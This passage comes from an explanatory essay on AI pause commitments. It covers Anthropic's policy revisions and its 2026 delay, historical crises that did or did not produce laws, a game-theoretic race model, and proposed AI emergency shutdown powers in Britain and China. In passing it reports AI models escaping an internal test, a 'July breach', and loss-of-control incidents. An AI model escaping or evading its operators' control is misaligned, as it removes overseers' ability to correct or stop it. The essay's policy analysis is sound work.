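Amodei still thought that the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and studying dangerous AI in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models show the relevant failures, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious argument for waiting until a trigger appears, but it assumes that developers will be willing to stop once stopping has become both useful and expensive.

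In September, Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan. It would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The rest required agreement among companies and then among governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei later outlined a law. ABC News quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match.

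That is close to the promise Anthropic had withdrawn nine months earlier, except that the law would also bind its rivals. The two positions are consistent if the problem is collective action. They also partly address Williams and Freund's complaint that a company with Anthropic's reasoning should press harder for regulation.

Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop building it if that belief changed. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but its trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe.

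### What the November delay achieved

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety work. Amodei said the delay could grow longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for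 research on making AI more capable.

Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but it slowed down anyway, for a period and on terms it chose. No written trigger led to the slowdown. Amodei cited neither of the situations in which version 3 promises a delay, and said only that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how these measures affect when dangerous capabilities will arrive. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Both pieces also consider the longer waiting period, of 60 to 90 days, that Amodei wants the law to impose.

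| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
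| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delay to pretraining has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to each new model, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had said could make a real difference.

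All these figures come from one forecasting model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. They also measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive, but what happens before then matters too. If 100 people work on safety instead of capabilities for six weeks, they add about eleven and a half person-years of safety work, even if the arrival date moves by only three days.

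Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei's September proposal was like slowing to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

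Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and moved for many reasons, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. It does suggest that a company can announce a short delay without investors punishing it.

### Why commitments loosen near the trigger

A company stands to lose more from a promise to pause as the trigger approaches. Suppose a company promises in 2023 to pause for six months if a dangerous capability appears, and thinks there is a 20% chance of that happening within three years. It gains goodwill at once, and its expected delay is only about five weeks. When the capability is about to appear, the expected delay from the same promise is the full six months. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the company will end the pause three months behind that rival, which may have built the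 dangerous model itself in the meantime.

Successive versions of Anthropic's policy fit this pattern. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this if any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 reversed the default, so Anthropic adopts the most demanding safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

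Anthropic also changed some of its triggers. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing, saying it no longer thought the ability dangerous enough at that level. Another threshold required the company to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3 dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

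The higher threshold may be close. ABC News reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR's estimate and the threshold use different baselines, so the estimate does not show that a model has crossed the threshold. If one did, version 3 would require further safety work and fuller reporting, but it would require a pause only if one of the two special situations also applied.

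Some of these revisions probably reflect learning. A company that knew almost nothing about dangerous capabilities in 2023 was bound to get some thresholds wrong. But if learning were the only cause, triggers should have become stricter about as often as they were relaxed. Anthropic did tighten its policy in October 2024, when it put the burden of proof on itself, and that change led to the safeguards of May 2025. Still, each major revision gave the company more freedom over whether to pause.

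### Each company on its own

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set out what each company should do about its own models. They include no shared trigger or agreement to stop together, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge whether its rivals are being careful.

Axios reports that while OpenAI was pausing in August 2026, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A month later Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the July breach had happened to it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might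 be hard to reach. OpenAI began and ended its September pause without an agreement, and Anthropic's delay came two months later.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask their employers to pause.

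Government would probably have to be involved. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without its support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Companies would also need to confirm that their rivals had really stopped, which evaluators with an employee's access could do. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, but this mainly reassures its competitors. Anthropic itself would feel safer about pausing only if evaluators were also working inside those competitors.

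## When crises have changed policy and when they have not

AI companies have found it hard to slow down together without help from governments, and supporters of pre-drafted policy expect governments to help only after a crisis. Their case rests on a theory of lawmaking that long predates the AI debate and on a few disasters that quickly led to new laws and treaties.

### Kingdon's policy windows

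The political scientist John Kingdon set out the theory in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on US health and transport policy. He described three separate "streams" of problems, policies and politics, rather than the sequence people tend to assume, in which officials notice a problem, look for a solution and then adopt it. Attention to problems rises and falls with events. Specialists work on policies whether or not anyone has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, lobbying and the public mood, and even with the appointment of a new judge, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A policy window opens when the three streams meet.

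Ideas in Kingdon's policy stream develop slowly. In a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, he describes specialists who try out ideas over lunch, circulate papers, introduce bills, amend them and float them again. He called this "softening up" and said it often takes years. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that public attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. People who want a policy to pass therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon wrote in a line that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes.

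A crisis can lead lawmakers to adopt a policy that was designed for a different problem. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress began to require proof that new drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had written the bill largely to lower drug prices, and nobody doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative.

Writers on AI policy often quote the economist Milton Friedman on how crises change policy. In a preface added to *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1982, Friedman (1962) wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought that books like his could do little to change opinion, which experience had changed far more, and that they were mainly useful for keeping alternatives available until events made a change necessary.

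Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden, visible and harmful events that draw public and political attention to a problem. In his article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he explains that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event, and that the outcome varies with the type of event and with how the people who work on the issue are organised. An oil spill, for instance, unlike a hurricane, has an obvious culprit and environmental groups that are ready to name it.

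Kingdon's theory is more useful for giving advice than for making predictions. Cairney (2017) observes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that Kingdon's concepts are popular because they are flexible enough to apply almost anywhere, and that most scholars apply them superficially. After any law has passed, somebody can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came together, but the theory includes no estimate of how often these fail to come together.

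### Four laws with earlier drafts

In each of the cases below, somebody had written at least part of the policy before the crisis.

| Law or treaty | Earlier draft | Event | Adoption | What the draft contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Senate bill, June 1933 | Poisonings from Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | 25 June 1938 | Much of the law, but not the rule that makers must show new drugs to be safe |
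| Two conventions on nuclear accidents | Voluntary guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Chernobyl explosion, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | A basis for the duties to warn and to help |
| US Oil Pollution Act | Bills from the mid-1970s onwards | *Exxon Valdez* spill, 24 March 1989 | 18 August 1990 | Rules on liability, and a dormant clean-up fund |
| US bank rescue (TARP) | Treasury plan, April 2008 | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | A plan to buy bad assets, which the Treasury then largely abandoned |

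According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018), the 1938 drug law began in early 1933, when Walter Campbell, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture. Tugwell had sent back a routine letter on how much lead arsenate farmers could leave on their fruit crops. Campbell explained the problem and then described the other faults of the existing law, which dated from 1906. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement that June, and it spent five years in Congress.

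In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, using a solvent chemically similar to antifreeze. It had not tested the product for safety, which the law did not then require. USP, an organisation that sets standards for medicines, puts the number of deaths at 107. Many of the victims were children. According to the FDA's history of the law that followed, the public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and reshaped its drug provisions. Because of the deaths, Congress added what became the law's best-known rule, that manufacturers had to show a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

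The bill might have passed even without the disaster. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to write the first bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Supporters spent the five years trying to stop Congress from passing one without the provisions they thought essential. Cavers's role gave him an interest in this account, but if he was right, the disaster mainly determined how strong the law would be.

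Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, and it admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden, where workers at a nuclear plant detected high radiation two days after the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on both subjects, but countries were free to ignore them. Government experts drafted the binding conventions that summer.

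The newsletter The Option Space gives most of the credit to the agency. The Soviet Union was already a member, both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, and its staff could both assess reactors and draft treaties. Without the agency, The Option Space argues, governments would have needed to create a forum first, which could have taken years. But the conventions required fairly little of their members, and both deal with what countries should do after an accident. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties.

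The oil law had been in draft the longest. Congress had debated how to make polluters pay since the mid-1970s, but members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In 1986 Congress created a fund to pay for cleaning up spills, but did not authorise anyone to collect or spend the money. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska, Congress let the states keep their own laws, brought the fund into use and required new tankers to have double hulls.

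The Treasury wrote its 2008 plan after a smaller crisis, the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. Officials called it the "break the glass" plan. It proposed that the government buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks, and it sketched alternatives, including buying shares in the banks. The Treasury's leaders expected Congress to refuse, so they did not ask for the money that spring.

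gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on preparing AI policy for a crisis, says that the rescue's terms came largely from a three-page proposal drafted months before. This seems to merge two documents. The April plan was longer, and the three-page text was the bill that the Treasury sent to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman failed. That bill asked for $700 billion and said that no court could review the Treasury's decisions. Congress added oversight and other conditions, and the House of Representatives still voted the bill down on 29 September, before a revised version passed four days later. By the middle of October, the Treasury had decided to put $250 billion into bank shares. The April plan had given officials a head start in comparing the options, but it had preferred the wrong one.

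None of the four drafts passed as written. They helped most with the parts that take longest to work out, such as who must pay, who is in charge and which options are practical. Older drafts did not always lead to faster laws. The bank rescue took 18 days and drew on a plan that was five months old, while the oil law took almost 17 months and drew on bills that went back about 15 years. Old bills come with long-standing disagreements, and a crisis may only give people a reason to settle them.

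### A warning that hurt nobody

The ozone treaty is the closest historical case to a commitment triggered by a measurement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Industry held off strict regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal "hole" in the layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an agreement to cut CFC production.

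By the time the discovery of the ozone hole became public, the UN Environment Programme had spent years on negotiations, and governments had adopted a framework treaty two months earlier. The Option Space adds that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and begun to support regulation. The protocol started with moderate cuts and made it easy to tighten them later. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, so they acted on incomplete evidence.

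The example is encouraging but unusual, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and expected to sell the replacements. AI developers have no similar replacement to sell if a government tells them to stop.

### Disasters without a strong treaty

The Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown on 28 March 1979. Around 140,000 people left the area, although the plant released very little radiation. US regulators changed their rules on training and emergency planning, but no treaty followed. The Option Space explains that the harm stayed within one country and that the United States could fix the faults alone.

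In December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and compare their records. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used it as the model for an international association. A minor warning can therefore lead to an institution that people copy after a worse accident.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan is harder for the theory to explain. It received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA was still there to organise a response, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. It probably mattered that much less contamination reached other countries than after Chernobyl, and that the 1986 treaties had already filled the most obvious gap. The next step would have been stricter control over how countries run their reactors, which governments are much less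 willing to accept.

Covid-19 was a much larger disaster than Fukushima. Chatham House gives an official toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. The pandemic also followed earlier warnings. The 2003 SARS outbreak led to stronger international rules on reporting disease. The 2014 Ebola epidemic led to calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement.

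Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Chatham House considers the outcome a failure that left little or no lasting international machinery for similar threats. The Option Space agrees on most of the facts but is somewhat more favorable, describing the agreement as the first binding global treaty devoted to pandemic preparedness. It also lists serious weaknesses: the agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and negotiators put off the question of how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens. That question was the hardest part of the agreement, and it was still unsettled more than five years after the first COVID-19 cases.

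### Old agendas after September 2001

Officials can also use a crisis to pass measures that have little to do with it. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. As gabsherm notes, the act was built mainly from earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. Some resembled wiretapping powers that Congress had declined to grant after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

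A measure passed after a crisis is better judged by whether it deals with the danger the crisis revealed than by its age, since any policy drafted in advance is older than its crisis. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, lets investigators search a home and tell the owner later. This power applies to any federal crime, and investigators have used it mostly in drug cases. The most serious example of a policy that failed this test is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official US policy since 1998, and the attacks made it politically possible, although the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq had helped to carry them out.

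Kingdon's theory would predict this, since policies develop separately from the problems people attach them to. Anyone who prepares a good AI law for a crisis will compete with people who have prepared bad ones, and the public will have little time to compare them. An expiry date is a partial safeguard. Congress set several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, which forced a later vote, but it then made most of them permanent.

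### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House compares the 2007–08 financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain.

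Chatham House concludes from these cases that four factors decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules: how people frame the event, who has the authority to respond, whether channels for joint action already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align.

| | Financial crisis | WannaCry | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A shared emergency with a cause that experts understood | A global attack that was not aimed at anyone in particular | Disputed origin, and expertise that became political |
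| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries with emergency powers | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, which people trusted for its expertise | A World Health Organization with no power to enforce its advice |
| Existing channels | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Informal contacts in Britain, but no international body in charge | International health rules, though countries mostly went their own way |
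| Incentives | All the major economies had failing banks | Everyone wanted the attack to stop | Governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another |
| Result | Stricter bank rules in many countries | Reforms in Britain, and little internationally | Weak international reform |

The financial crisis produced the strongest rules. One works like an if-then commitment. Regulators score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Chatham House also notes that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

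The four factors are sensible, but three cases cannot show which of them matters most. Covid-19 scored badly on nearly all of them, so any one could have been decisive. Framing can also help one kind of response but not another. British ministers presented Covid-19 as a security threat, which freed up resources at home, while the dispute over the virus's origin damaged cooperation abroad. Chatham House also says that harm is more likely to lead to durable rules when it falls equally on all the major powers. A pandemic comes close to doing that, so shared harm is not enough on its own.

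On these criteria, an AI-assisted pandemic would be one of the worst focusing events to rely on, because it would be hard to trace and governments would have reasons to blame each other. An AI failure that hit banks or power grids in several large countries would be more likely to change policy, provided that its cause was clear. This supports Chatham House's advice to build institutions and agree on texts beforehand, although such preparation can't determine which kind of crisis occurs.

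### The drafts that nobody used

Histories of crisis lawmaking tend to start with a famous law and look back for its origins. Most will find an earlier draft, because specialists are always writing drafts. Drafts that failed leave far fewer records. Cairney and Zahariadis report that many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

Studying only the disasters that led to laws can make having a draft ready look more important than it was. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 100 disasters, that somebody had a draft ready for 80 of them, and that 19 led to a major law. If 15 of those laws had a draft behind them, then 19% of the prepared disasters led to a law, compared with 20% of the unprepared ones (4 of 20), so preparation made no difference. If only 1 of the 20 unprepared disasters had led to a law, preparation would have nearly quadrupled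 the chance of success, though about four in five prepared disasters would still not have led to a law. A historian who knows only about the laws that passed would see in both cases that most had drafts, and could not tell whether the drafts had helped.

Friedman gave a rare count of failures as well as successes. His book listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, such as tariffs and rent control. In the 1982 preface, he wrote that only one of them, peacetime conscription, had ended in the previous twenty years, and that the country had moved further from his principles on many of the others. Those years included several crises, among them the Vietnam War, two oil shocks and high inflation. One change in fourteen is few for so many crises, though ending conscription affected millions of young men.

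US gun law offers a clear example of a crisis failing to change policy. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators from both parties then proposed background checks on buyers at gun shows and online, an idea that campaigners had promoted for years and that most voters supported. Well-organised opponents still blocked the proposal in the Senate on 17 April 2013, when it won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, after another school shooting.

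The studies of warning shots share this bias to some degree. The Option Space chose cases partly because people often mention them in debates about AI, and it calls its conclusions a rough map that cannot predict outcomes. Both it and Chatham House included failures, which makes them more useful than a list of successes. A fair test would take every serious accident in several industries, first record which had a draft law waiting, and then count the laws that followed.

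The case of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission shows how hard it is to assign credit even when a draft succeeds. The commission advised Congress on cyber defence and published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. That December, officials learned of a major intrusion into government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. According to gabsherm, a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents drew heavily on the commission's work, and governments or agencies carried out about 80% of its recommendations within five years. But a ransomware attack also shut down a major fuel pipeline in May 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine weeks before the law passed, so any of these events may have mattered most.

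Selection bias is a reason to expect less from draft laws, but writing one takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, so it can be worthwhile even if the law has only a small chance of passing. The bias is a bigger problem for a plan that postpones everything else on the assumption that a crisis will get the law passed.

### Would a warning slow the race by itself?

A warning could in principle work without any new law, if it frightened developers into slowing down. The race model introduced earlier, from David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, implies that it would not, and the payoffs show why. The system is worth V to whichever of two rivals deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both rivals suffer damage D. A developer compares two expected payoffs:

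- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it does not affect the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large the catastrophe. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose that I is 10, π is 50% and D is 100. Each developer will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. But deployment has a positive expected value for the developer only if the prize is worth more than 120, given the possible catastrophe. Between 20 and 120, the developer deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose more if its rival went first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces both rivals that D is 200, the upper figure rises to 220 but the lower one stays at 20, so the warning doesn't delay deployment.

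It can also bring deployment forward. If a developer thinks its own system has a 55% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, it has a second reason to go first, which is to prevent the riskier deployment. With D at 100, it will deploy for any prize worth more than about 9, and with D at 200 it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium", and it is largest for the developers who are most worried about catastrophe.

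Most of this follows from assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer does not. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds back can expect peace, so the worse a war would be, the stronger the reason to hold back. The AI race would be more like that, and a warning would have some effect, if there were even a modest chance that the rival would also hold back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody deploys when one developer waits. In the first example, the prize that triggers deployment then rises from 20 to 30, and a warning that doubles D raises it to 40. If the chance is 50%, the trigger is 70 before the warning and 120 after it.

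Other assumptions in the model favor the same result. The loser gets nothing, both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe, and the model compares the two choices at a single moment near the end of the race. Systems become safer with more research time, but a developer that waits gains no safety because its rival deploys at once. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose before the race is under way, so a warning may do more good early than late.

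Real developers have not behaved exactly as Tan's model predicts. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 without a new liability law or treaty in place. But their pauses lasted only weeks and neither company gave up its competitive position, so the model may still be fairly accurate for longer and more expensive pauses.

Tan's remedies would change the payoffs directly. If rivals agreed to share the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. Alternatively, a regulator could require developers to deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if it did no harm. The penalty has to come before the harm because nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. In the two-player model, the deposit would have to be twice D to make a developer as careful as society would want. Tan concedes that nobody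 could post such a sum against global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still delay unsafe deployment and that the full amount might be practical for survivable disasters.

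## Policies prepared for an AI crisis

A government can prepare for an AI crisis by drafting a text, such as a treaty or a bill, or by creating a legal power, such as a minister's authority to order a shutdown. It can also train a team or build a physical means of stopping AI systems. Published plans often mix these preparations, but only some of them could still be made once the crisis had started.

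| Preparation | Example | Could people produce it during the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A draft treaty banning certain AI models | Yes, though usually too late to affect the first crisis |
| Legal power | Authority to close a data centre | Sometimes, if the legislature can meet and agree within days |
| Trained team | Experts who can trace an attack to an AI system | Only in part, because trust and practice take months or years to build |
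| Physical means | Cut-off switches, secure phone lines, backup controls for power and water | Hardly at all |

Drafting a text takes the fewest resources of these preparations and is the easiest to do late. For example, governments wrote two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl. But nobody could fit cut-off switches to the world's data centres in the week after an AI system escaped.

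### Treaties kept ready

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House set three requirements for an "off-the-shelf" treaty. First, it must have a fixed core, with its scope, main duties and wording agreed by governments beforehand, along with general terms for enforcement. Second, the rest should come in modules that governments can match to the crisis and amend later. Third, the treaty should use existing enforcement bodies.

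For example, the core might be a duty to report and withdraw any model that crosses an agreed red line, with separate modules for banking, weapons and disease. After an AI failure that stopped banks from operating, governments would adopt the core and the banking module. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, could monitor whether governments complied.

Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons. A full draft, led by the United States, existed years before enough governments supported the amendment. Negotiators also held informal meetings where countries could try out positions without committing themselves. The amendment became part of the Montreal Protocol, which already had compliance rules.

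However, no sudden disaster preceded Kigali, and it amended a treaty that was already 29 years old, while AI has no such treaty. The case shows that a draft can remain usable for years until governments are ready for it, but it is weak evidence that governments would adopt one in a panic.

Chatham House suggests that officials agree on a treaty's wording in calm times and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments decide whether to bring it into force. This makes drafting easier but postpones the hardest questions. Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement did the same with the question of sharing pathogen samples.

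International organisations can also prepare procedures that need no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for cross-border incidents. These would probably be more useful than a treaty in the first week of a crisis, because governments would not have to ratify them.

### Emergency powers in Britain

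Chatham House also wants governments to hold emergency powers that take effect automatically when a trigger is met. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and ask their foreign counterparts for help. Courts and legislators would oversee how officials use these powers.

Britain has debated such powers in detail. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. In the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties proposed "last-resort powers" to fill the gap. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, with reasonable grounds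 to believe three things:

- someone or something has compromised an important network or information system
- an AI system that a data centre has made available caused the compromise or contributed to it
- the compromise has a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the government, and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The amendment's main strength is that it combines the power to order a shutdown with the equipment and drills needed to carry it out.

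Its definitions leave a large gap because they cover an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. On a strict reading, the minister could not act against a model that had escaped from a developer's internal test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. In practice, the minister also could not act against a system running on servers abroad.

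MPs had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By September, ministers were exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). In October, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

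### China's four phases

China's general plan for national emergencies of February 2025 already lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI services, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

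Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, argue that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They propose adding safety frameworks, which they call frontier safety policies. Chinese companies must already register public-facing AI services and pass an assessment of 31 risks. Under the proposal, a developer would also have to name several dangerous capabilities that its model does not yet have and specify the safeguards it would add if a model reached them. The model would also have to be tested for catastrophic risk.

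The framework would help in the preparation phase, and repeated testing would help in the early-warning phase, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in measures like fire-resistant building codes than in measures like fire escapes.

They cover the later phases in less detail but suggest some measures. A developer could cut off access to a dangerous model, computing companies could suspend the hardware it runs on, and outside experts whom officials had already vetted could help. Afterwards, investigators would look for mistakes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse what had happened.

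A legal requirement would change more in China than it might elsewhere, because voluntary promises there have produced little. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. The proposal builds on a registration system for services offered to the public, however, so like the British amendment, it could miss an unreleased model. Zhang and colleagues also concede that frameworks work best against foreseen dangers and that companies may under-report.

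### Who picks up the phone

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how ready governments and developers were for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot promptly stop it. They found no agreement on which signs to look for, and no clear threshold at which an incident should lead to an emergency response. They recommend regular training for developers' staff, compulsory reporting to government and protection for whistleblowers.

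*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers one possible threshold. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report the incident within 24 hours to a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency containment.

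Existing reporting rules are looser. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. All three depend on a recipient who understands the report and can act on it.

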